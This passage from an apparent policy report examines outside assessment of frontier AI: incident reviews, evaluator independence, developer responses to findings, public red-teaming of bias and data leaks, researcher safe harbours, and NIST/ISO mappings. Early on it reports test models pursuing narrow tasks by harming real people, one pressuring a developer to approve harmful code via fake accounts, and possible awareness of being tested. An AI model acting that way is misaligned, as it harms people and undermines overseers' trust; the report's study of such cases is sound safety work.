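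Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to assemble evidence for someone else.

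XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater awareness of being tested, and a developer working alone could easily have settled on the first, more flattering explanation.

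Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security improvements the company made after these incidents. It attributes the incidents partly to the company's models being willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and not only to the faulty test environment that had connected them to the internet.

### Whether developers respond to findings

These cases come from a few companies that agreed to unusual scrutiny. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers a wider range of evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

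The researchers classified a minority of those findings, 211, as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding.

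They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce a fix without saying who found the fault. A repair that only the evaluator reported wouldn't count either. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57%, not 14%. The study also covers only published evaluations, so it misses warnings that evaluators gave developers privately.

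Even so, the result is a serious criticism of the present system, because customers and regulators can't rely on repairs that nobody reports, and evaluators can't easily test whether an undisclosed fix works. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response and follow-up. Casper also contributed to Charnock and colleagues' case for embedded assessment, so the two works are not entirely independent support for more oversight.

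### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Assessors depend on staff to explain what is missing from documents and logs. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Wijk and colleagues describe many of the researchers they dealt with as forthcoming and collaborative. Six weeks after their report came out, a dispute over three dismissals made it less certain that staff elsewhere in the company would be as open.

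On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but it did not publicly explain what each person had done.

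The researchers dispute this account. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was because of how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

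Both sides could be partly right. An employee with permission to speak to an assessor can still share something the permission doesn't cover, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches to decide between these explanations.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly, regardless of who is right. An employee who learns that a colleague lost a job after dealing with METR, but not which rule the colleague broke, has a reason to say less in an interview. The three researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissal have already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Nobody has published evidence that measures this effect, but assessors should still be careful about reading much into staff silence.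 A written agreement on what staff may share would help, since it would protect employees who follow it and make a real breach easier to prove.

### Independence, capacity and the evidence so far

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest.

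METR's published work seems independent of the companies it assesses. METR found basic flaws in Anthropic's survey, called the case on misalignment far from adequate and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

On the other hand, METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews. An honest assessor would do that if the risk really was low each time, but a lenient one might do it too, because criticising an argument causes a developer much less trouble than rejecting its conclusion. The four agreements therefore don't show whether METR was lenient. We would learn more from seeing how METR and a developer behaved after METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

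Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about friendships, because Anthropic granted METR's new access voluntarily and no outside body can order the company to continue it. The company's formal internal checks haven't filled this gap. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

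Outside assessors are also short of people. One METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, three people wrote the October review, and two METR employees and one Redwood scientist investigated the work of more than a thousand AI agents. METR received funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August, so money is probably not its main constraint. Because METR does so many of the assessments, a blind spot in its methods can affect all of them. Coverage is uneven too. All the company-specific assessments in METR's list for 2026 cover Anthropic or OpenAI, while Google and Meta took part only in the joint exercise.

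More evaluators wouldn't solve every problem with the methods. If models can recognise tests, a second team using similar tests may get the same misleading result. If evaluators need AI to read the evidence, they also need a way to check whether that AI is reliable. A second team could help most by using another model for the analysis and checking a random sample by hand.

Outside testing also carries risks. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, and the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access before the model acted against real people. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but its staff now work with far more valuable systems than they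 did when most evaluations used only a finished model.

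## Consulting users, affected groups and independent researchers

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute employ experts who know how to make a model attack a network or evade its overseers, but these experts would probably not think to ask which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Testers at a public event in Asia asked this question and got biased answers.

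### What each group knows

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) gives several reasons why a developer's own testers miss harms. They may know too much about the test, they tend to use the company's categories of harm instead of the ones users would name, and their backgrounds may be too similar. Published lists of harms are also too general to use as written. A tester in India who sees "bias" on such a list might look for caste prejudice, which a tester in California could easily overlook. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily help, because the contract may specify which dangers to test for.

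| Group | What its members know | What they can best inform |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How they really use a model, and when they trust it too much | The list of harms, the tests |
| Affected people who may never use it | What an error costs them, and whether anyone corrects it | The list of harms, the tolerance, the response to incidents |
| Downstream developers | How the model behaves inside a product | The tests, the response to incidents |
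| Independent researchers | Weaknesses that the developer missed or played down | The tests, the response to incidents |

Users and affected people can both say which errors they would accept in return for which benefits, which is useful evidence for whoever has the authority to set the risk tolerance. Users can't speak for affected people, such as loan applicants whom a bank's model wrongly rejects. Neither group can estimate the chance of a biological attack, so consultation can't replace the risk analysis.

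Developers need to consult early. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the planning stage determines which kinds of impact get attention and whom the organisation engages. People who first see a model after the developer has chosen the tests can comment on the results, but they are too late to add to the harms being tested for.

### Choosing a method

Consultation before release, through interviews or workshops, works best when the developer knows roughly who would be harmed. A company that plans to sell a model to hospitals can ask patients and nurses how a wrong answer would affect them. The company has to recruit these people deliberately. A random sample of 500 people would include only about five members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to reveal much about the group's problems.

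A representative panel is better for questions about values, such as whether an AI agent should spend someone's money without asking. Organisers choose members who resemble the wider population and may give them balanced information and time to discuss it. This produces an informed opinion but doesn't test the model.

Public red-teaming events, in which many people try to make a system fail, can find failures that a small team would miss, but they can't show how often ordinary users encounter those failures, because participants are deliberately looking for them. Field testing, in which people simply use a system, provides some of this information. NIST says it can show what content people were exposed to, and whether, how often and for whom the interaction did good or harm. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which NIST tried field testing with seven applications from five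 organisations. According to NIST (2025), the final analysis combined experts' judgements of the conversations with the testers' perceptions.

Feedback from downstream developers matters most after a model changes. Suppose a firm that makes hospital software finds that, since the last update, the model's summaries sometimes omit drug allergies. The firm would need to tell the original developer which version was at fault, what prompts the software sent and how often the error occurred. The original developer has to share information too. Barrett and colleagues want developers to tell downstream developers, users and affected communities in what circumstances a system could cause harm.

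Everyone else needs a channel for reporting flaws and incidents. It should accept reports from people who aren't customers, because the victim of a fake intimate image, for example, may not have an account and so couldn't use a button inside a chatbot. Someone should also have the power to act on urgent reports. Outsiders can rarely judge how well these channels work. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that the use of models and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

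### Public red-teaming in Singapore and the United States

In November and December 2024, a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the participants were 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people online. They tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore.

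Before the event, the specialists from each country agreed on the kinds of bias that worried them most. India added caste to the organisers' list, and South Korea added physical appearance. IMDA told testers to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. In half a day, the testers recorded 1,335 biased responses. Questions that sounded positive were especially effective at eliciting bias. For example, asking which Chinese city was the richest worked better than asking which was the poorest.

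The exercise is good evidence that ordinary questions can produce biased answers, but its percentages are harder to interpret. Testers got 86.1% of their successes with a single message, but the organisers designed the scoring partly to encourage single messages, which are easier to turn into automated tests. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. If testers also wrote about 70% of their messages in regional languages, the success rate would be about the same in those languages as in English. IMDA calls the results indicative and notes that the testers' language skills influenced them.

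A later round covered apps that leak private data, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. In one comparison in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from a simulated app in English. In Khmer, the same app disclosed the data in response to the first simple question. This comparison involved only one participant and one app, so it doesn't establish how large the gap usually is, but it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a safeguard tested in English works in other languages.

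The first exercise led to more testing. IMDA said it would use the data to build benchmarks, and India's national AI programme began considering a similar exercise in more of the country's languages. IMDA's summary doesn't mention a change to any of the four models.

The American exercise covered a narrower subject but was open to a wider range of people. In September and October 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online event that Humane Intelligence ran as part of NIST's pilot. Any adult living in the United States could join. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an event at a security conference, where they tested office software from four companies.

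Choosing the highest scorers makes sense for finding technical weaknesses, but the people who are good at breaking systems may not be the people those systems harm. Kennedy and colleagues say the 30 still came from many backgrounds. They conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and could work in most places that develop AI. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which ran all three events, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

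### What companies did with the public's advice

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects and gave reasons, without having to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

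People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had trained the AI model partly on data about human preferences. Where the Model Spec was vague, the model may have favoured the answer people tend to like.

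OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers considered dangers that the survey hadn't raised, such as political persuasion aimed at huge numbers of people. This concern is reasonable, since someone who likes one persuasive answer may not want a system that produces millions of them, but OpenAI could have described the problem to the participants and asked whether they still held the same view. It also said that public input was less likely to change higher-priority rules in the Model Spec.

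A forum in November 2025 gave people more time to think but had less visible effect. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to bring together 503 people from the United States and India for a discussion of AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including CDT, checked the briefing material for balance. Participants then questioned experts and talked in small groups.

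They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. The request for approval is specific enough that anyone can check whether a company's agents meet it.

The lab doesn't report that any of the six companies changed a product as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the discussions underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions assume that people will use agents, so a participant who thought the companies should delay agents altogether would have had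 to object to the questions themselves.

### Protecting people who look for flaws

Many independent researchers test released models without a contract or an invitation. They often have to break the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

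Most of this evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and the researchers would benefit from the protection they propose. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried about the consequences to start research, so it may understate how much research the rules prevent.

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, like the one contracted evaluators need, for anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. Without it, a company might sue researchers in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The second is a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and offers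 an appeal if it suspends one by mistake.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and avoid harming users. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This practice, known as coordinated disclosure, comes from software security. It gives the company time to fix a flaw but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely. With AI, the same trick may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who told only one company and then published could expose the others' customers.

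One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on a person's conduct rather than their job title, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for research on bias or privacy, but less well for biological weapons, where a dangerous answer can cause harm before anyone reviews the researcher's conduct. For such subjects, it is safer to follow their other suggestion and have universities or similar bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

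In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers relied on the goodwill of companies that their findings might embarrass. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts, and not problems such as a model producing hate speech. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear.

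Progress since then has been slow. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, but not Anthropic, credit for disclosing information about paying people to report AI flaws. Their index scores disclosure, however, and Anthropic's current policy offers rewards for reporting ways to bypass its safeguards.

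In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It could save researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company, but it protects them only where a company adopts it. CyberScoop reports that it builds partly on a promise the US Justice Department made about four years earlier not to seek charges over good-faith security research. A company can't make that promise on the government's behalf, so some tests, such as checking whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures, may need protection in law.

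### Telling real consultation from show

Critics suspect that much of this activity is public relations. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) examined six exercises, mostly by companies, and noted that industry teams don't disclose all their methods. The design of the panels also supports this suspicion, since OpenAI chose the requests that people judged, and the forum's questions were based on the premise that companies would deploy agents. Neither the exercises in Singapore and the United States nor the two panels asked people how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept, although that decision affects them most.

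The charge fits some cases better than others. OpenAI changed its rules, published the data and admitted that it had rejected some advice, which a company interested only in publicity would have little reason to do. The organisers of Singapore's exercise published findings that were unflattering to the models. The forum is harder to defend until one of its six sponsors identifies a decision that the forum changed.

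A reader can assess a consultation by looking for a record of what the organisers asked, what they heard, what changed, and why they rejected any advice. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document the options and their reasons when choosing safeguards, and this practice would also suit consultations. For example, if testers find that a bank's chatbot reveals customers' data in Khmer, the record should include the testers' instructions, the failures they found, the repair, and the result of a second test. If the testers advised the bank to withdraw the chatbot in Cambodia and it refused, the record should also explain why.

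Participant numbers and approving quotations from executives can't substitute for any of this. Organisers should also show participants the conclusions before publishing them, so that participants can object if they have been misunderstood. OpenAI didn't do this, and it concedes that its interpretation may not perfectly match what participants meant.

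## How these practices map onto the NIST framework and ISO standards

The NIST framework and ISO standards include provisions for most of the practices described so far. Customers, auditors and regulators often refer to those provisions by number, so a developer that knows which ones its work satisfies can keep one set of records for all three groups. However, none of these documents sets a limit on how capable or dangerous a model may be.

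### What NIST asks for and what it leaves open

The core of the NIST AI RMF is a set of 72 short statements, called subcategories, each describing something an organisation should do or have in place. NIST says the actions in the framework aren't a checklist and lets organisations choose which subcategories to use. A company that claims to follow the framework may have adopted only a few, so outsiders should ask which ones and what evidence it has for each.

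Under Map 1.5 of the NIST framework, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. Under Govern 1.3, it uses that tolerance to decide how much risk management work it needs. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass/fail threshold, because the organisation has to show before deployment that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that it can fail safely.

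Organisations set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a company risking its own money better than a frontier developer, whose models mostly endanger other people.

NIST does restrict this freedom by advising that development and deployment stop safely where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are "present". A developer that accepted a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe could satisfy Map 1.5 by writing the figure down, but it would struggle to argue that no catastrophic risk was present. It is unclear whether a chance of 1 in 10,000 would also count as "present".

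The passage is also easy to miss because it is in an introductory chapter rather than among the 72 subcategories. Under the closest subcategory, Manage 1.1, the organisation only determines whether development or deployment should proceed.

The NIST framework defines residual risk in two ways. Manage 1.4 defines it as the sum of all "unmitigated" risks, while the introductory chapter uses ISO's definition, the risk that remains after treatment. If a filter stops 90% of attacks, the risk from the other 10% is clearly residual under ISO's definition, but a developer could read Manage 1.4 as excluding it because the filter had mitigated the risk. ISO's definition is therefore safer to use.

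None of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories mentions red-teaming by name. It fits mainly under Measure 1.1, under which an organisation chooses how to measure its risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any it can't or won't measure. Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience, is also relevant, especially to tests of safeguards. Developers should record safeguard tests separately from capability tests run with the safeguards off, because only safeguard tests can meet Measure 2.3, which calls for testing in conditions similar to deployment.

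Measure 2.2 covers the protection of human subjects, which matters for uplift trials like the one with 153 novices. Measure 2.13 covers evaluating whether an organisation's tests are effective, so a developer would record there that a benchmark had become too easy or that a model seemed to recognise it.

Measure 1.3 is the main provision on independent assessment. It calls for regular assessments by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a developer can satisfy it with staff from another department. It also calls for consulting outside experts, users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Read literally, this lets a company with a high tolerance for risk consult fewer of the people who would bear that risk.

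Other parts of the NIST framework have firmer provisions on consultation. Govern 5 covers policies for collecting feedback from outside the development team and building it into the system. Under Map 5.2, organisations should have staff and procedures to do this regularly. Under Measure 4, experts and users help the organisation check whether its measurements reflect how the system behaves in practice. Measure 3.3 provides for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions.

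Under Manage 1, the organisation decides whether to release the system, ranks its risks, plans a response to the most important ones, and documents the residual risk for end users and companies that acquire the system. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for these decisions.

Govern 6 and Manage 3 mostly concern suppliers and add little on outside assessment. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the Playbook, NIST's collection of suggested actions, includes under Govern 6.1 the question of whether independent third parties can audit the system.

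### The Generative AI Profile and the pending revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include easier access to weapons information, false statements made confidently, harmful bias and easier hacking. Its suggested actions mainly address governance, tracing where content came from, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents.

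The profile is more useful for listing harms than for setting thresholds. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so the 12 risks don't include loss of control or automated AI research, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for the latter. The section on weapons is also out of date. It cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, but OpenAI now treats Astra as having reached its High threshold for biology.

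In the passage on unacceptable risk that Barrett and colleagues quote, the profile also changes catastrophic risks that "are present" to large-scale risks that "could occur". Taken literally, the new wording would require stopping almost every frontier model, because nobody can show that the chance of large-scale harm is zero. A developer that relies on this passage still has to specify how likely the harm must be before it stops.

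According to NIST, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised version as future work. NIST will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework, according to the Playbook's *Map* page.

The instruction most obviously affects Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. The provisions on tolerance, red-teaming and independent assessors don't mention any of the subjects named in the instruction. NIST could still rewrite or renumber them for other reasons, so developers should record which version of the framework they follow.

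Some of NIST's newer documents are more practical for people who run tests. Early in 2026, NIST published draft guidelines (NIST AI 800-2) on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October, is meant to help organisations assess an AI system thoroughly. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. These drafts can improve the evidence a developer collects under Measure, but they leave the developer to choose its risk tolerance.

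### The Berkeley Profile

NIST wrote the framework for every kind of organisation and AI system. Barrett and colleagues adapted it for developers of large general-purpose models and reissued their Profile as version 1.1 in January 2025. They treat nine steps as the minimum:

- Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
- Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
- Work out whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
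- Red-team the model (Measure 1.1).
- Keep track of important risks, including those that nobody can yet measure (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
- Reduce risk throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
- Report risk factors to people inside and outside the company (Govern 4.2).
- Take on the tasks that the company is able, or best placed, to do (Govern 2.1).
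- Check or update all of these before each major decision to proceed (Manage 1.1).

The Profile covers models that a company plans to use only internally as well as those it plans to sell. Measure 2.6 refers to a system "to be deployed", which a developer might take to exclude a research model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so the Profile's wider scope is an improvement.

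Barrett and colleagues go furthest beyond NIST in their guidance on Map 1.5. They want thresholds to reflect both the company's own risk tolerance and widely shared views about what is unacceptable for users, affected communities and society. A threshold can be a number, a description or both. For frontier models, which may have unknown abilities, they suggest leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

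In their example of a threshold in words, a company would not develop or deploy an AI agent capable of causing physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, if there was also a substantial chance that the agent would not follow human intentions and nobody could adequately prevent or detect this. The example is sensible but hard to check, because one developer could take "substantial" to mean 1% and another 30%. The later Berkeley recommendations by Raman and colleagues are easier to check because they include numerical limits on uplift.

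Barrett and colleagues also pick out the most relevant parts of NIST's Playbook. For Map 1.5, these include identifying the level of risk above which the company would not deploy a system or would have to withdraw it early, and recording the assumptions behind that level. For Govern 4.1, they include protection for whistleblowers, which matters if outside assessors are to get candid answers from staff. For Govern 5.1, the Profile recommends seeking the views of people developers might not consider stakeholders, such as the workers who label training data and the artists whose work companies collect for it.

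A separate mapping document matches the Profile to other standards and rules, including ISO/IEC 23894, the EU's AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It can save a developer from writing similar documents several times. But a match only means that two provisions cover related subjects, so the developer still has to check whether one is stricter.

Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* describes how the team that wrote the Profile applied its first version retrospectively to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, rating how far each model's developer had fulfilled each step. The team did the same for version 1.1 with newer models and published the results separately.

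A test like this works well for finding steps that are too vague to grade. It measures a developer's conduct less well because outsiders can rate only what they can find, so a low rating may mean that the developer skipped a step or that it never published the evidence. The test also can't show whether following the guidance makes harm less likely.

### The ISO and IEC standards

ISO publishes many of its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and labels those "ISO/IEC". The relevant documents serve different purposes, and a company can be certified to only one of them, ISO/IEC 42001.

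ISO 31000, the general standard behind the five-stage process described earlier, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A six-week delay to a release is a risk under ISO 31000 because it threatens the company's revenue, but not under Guide 51, since it harms nobody. A company that keeps a single ISO 31000 risk register could end up comparing the risk of a late release with the risk of a chemical attack.

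The documents also differ on what counts as dealing with a risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 includes transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces harm. NIST allows the same responses in Manage 1.3. A developer that insures itself against lawsuits over a model has treated its own financial risk, but the model is as dangerous as before. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction", which excludes transfer and acceptance. For frontier AI, this is a good reason to follow Guide 51 where it differs from ISO 31000.

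Guide 51 defines tolerable risk in terms of the current values of society, whereas NIST refers to an organisation's readiness to bear risk. That difference supports the view of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues that companies should not set thresholds alone. However, Guide 51 is advice for people who write standards, so a developer can borrow its definitions but can't comply with it as it would with a product standard.

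ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* says the standard follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds material such as a list of AI risk sources and a guide to the stages of a system's life. The standard only offers guidance, so nobody can be certified against it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI work. The company must assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and separately assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls (specific measures a company can adopt) for areas such as testing, data and incident reporting.

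ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to let outside evaluators test its models. Its section on third-party relationships covers suppliers, customers and how responsibilities are divided among them. The internal audit it requires must be impartial, but the company's own staff can carry it out. NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its framework's subcategories to ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk pairs the framework's provision on independent assessors with the internal audit programme, which is the closest equivalent in the standard.

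ISO and IEC added two companion standards to ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, including when to assess them and how to document the results. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors who meet these requirements are qualified to examine management systems, but not necessarily to judge whether a model could help make a weapon.

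A technical specification on red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, was still in development in 2025. Until it is finalized, developers have to rely on the general requirements for testing and on guidance from other sources.

### The provisions side by side

The table lists the provisions closest to each practice. Numbers beginning with B refer to guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the same numbering as the controls in Annex A.

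| Practice | NIST AI RMF | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Other ISO documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | Govern 1.3, Map 1.5 | 6.3.4 | 6.1.1 | Guide 51 |
| Estimating risk and comparing it with the tolerance | Map 5.1, Measure 2.6 | 6.4.3, 6.4.4 | 6.1.2, 8.2 | Guide 51 |
| Red-teaming | Measure 1.1, Measure 2.7 | 6.4.3 | B.6.2.4 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 |
| Independent assessment | Measure 1.3 | 6.6 | 9.2 (internal audit) | ISO/IEC 42006 (certifiers only) |
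| Consulting users and affected groups | Govern 5, Map 5.2, Measure 4 | 6.2 | 6.1.4, 8.4, B.5.4, B.5.5, B.8.3 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Deciding on release | Manage 1 | 6.4.4, 6.5 | 6.1.3, 8.3, B.6.2.5 | – |
| Oversight by senior managers | Govern 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.1, 9.3 | – |
| Reporting incidents | Govern 4.3, Manage 4.3 | 6.7 | B.8.4 | – |
| Managing suppliers | Govern 6, Manage 3 | – | B.10.2, B.10.3 | – |

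Few of these matches are exact. In ISO 31000, for example, consultation is a continuing part of the process, while a company could carry out much of an ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment without speaking to anyone affected. The table matches red-teaming with the control on verification and validation, which is the closest in substance, although NIST's crosswalk doesn't pair that control with Measure 2.7.

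The crosswalk uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and some of its labels are wrong. For example, it calls B.2.2 "AI policy" in one place and "Customers" in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page also marks an early crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 as superseded by a revised one from NIST. Anyone who plans to cite a clause in a contract or an audit should first check it against the published standard.

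### One release decision in both systems

The developer in the earlier example about chemical attacks will accept at most 0.01 extra successful attacks a year. The developer's lower estimate is that the model would add 0.08 a year without safeguards.

Before testing, the developer records its risk tolerance, the date, its reasons and the assumption that extremists make twenty attempts a year. This document can be used for both Map 1.5 and clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The developer also names the executives responsible for the decision, to address Govern 2.3 and clause 5.3 of the ISO standard.

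The company then records the attack scenario and the evidence for each probability. In the NIST framework, this belongs under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of each impact. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment may include dangers to the company, such as lawsuits, while the impact assessment must address the people an attack could injure.

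Most of the next records come from the red team's report. Under Measure 2.1, the developer documents the test materials, measures and tools. Under Measure 1.3, it records who did the assessment and how independent they were. For Measure 1.1, the developer also needs to list the risks it didn't measure, which might include an untested route to making the weapon. In the ISO system, the same report would count as evidence of verification and validation.

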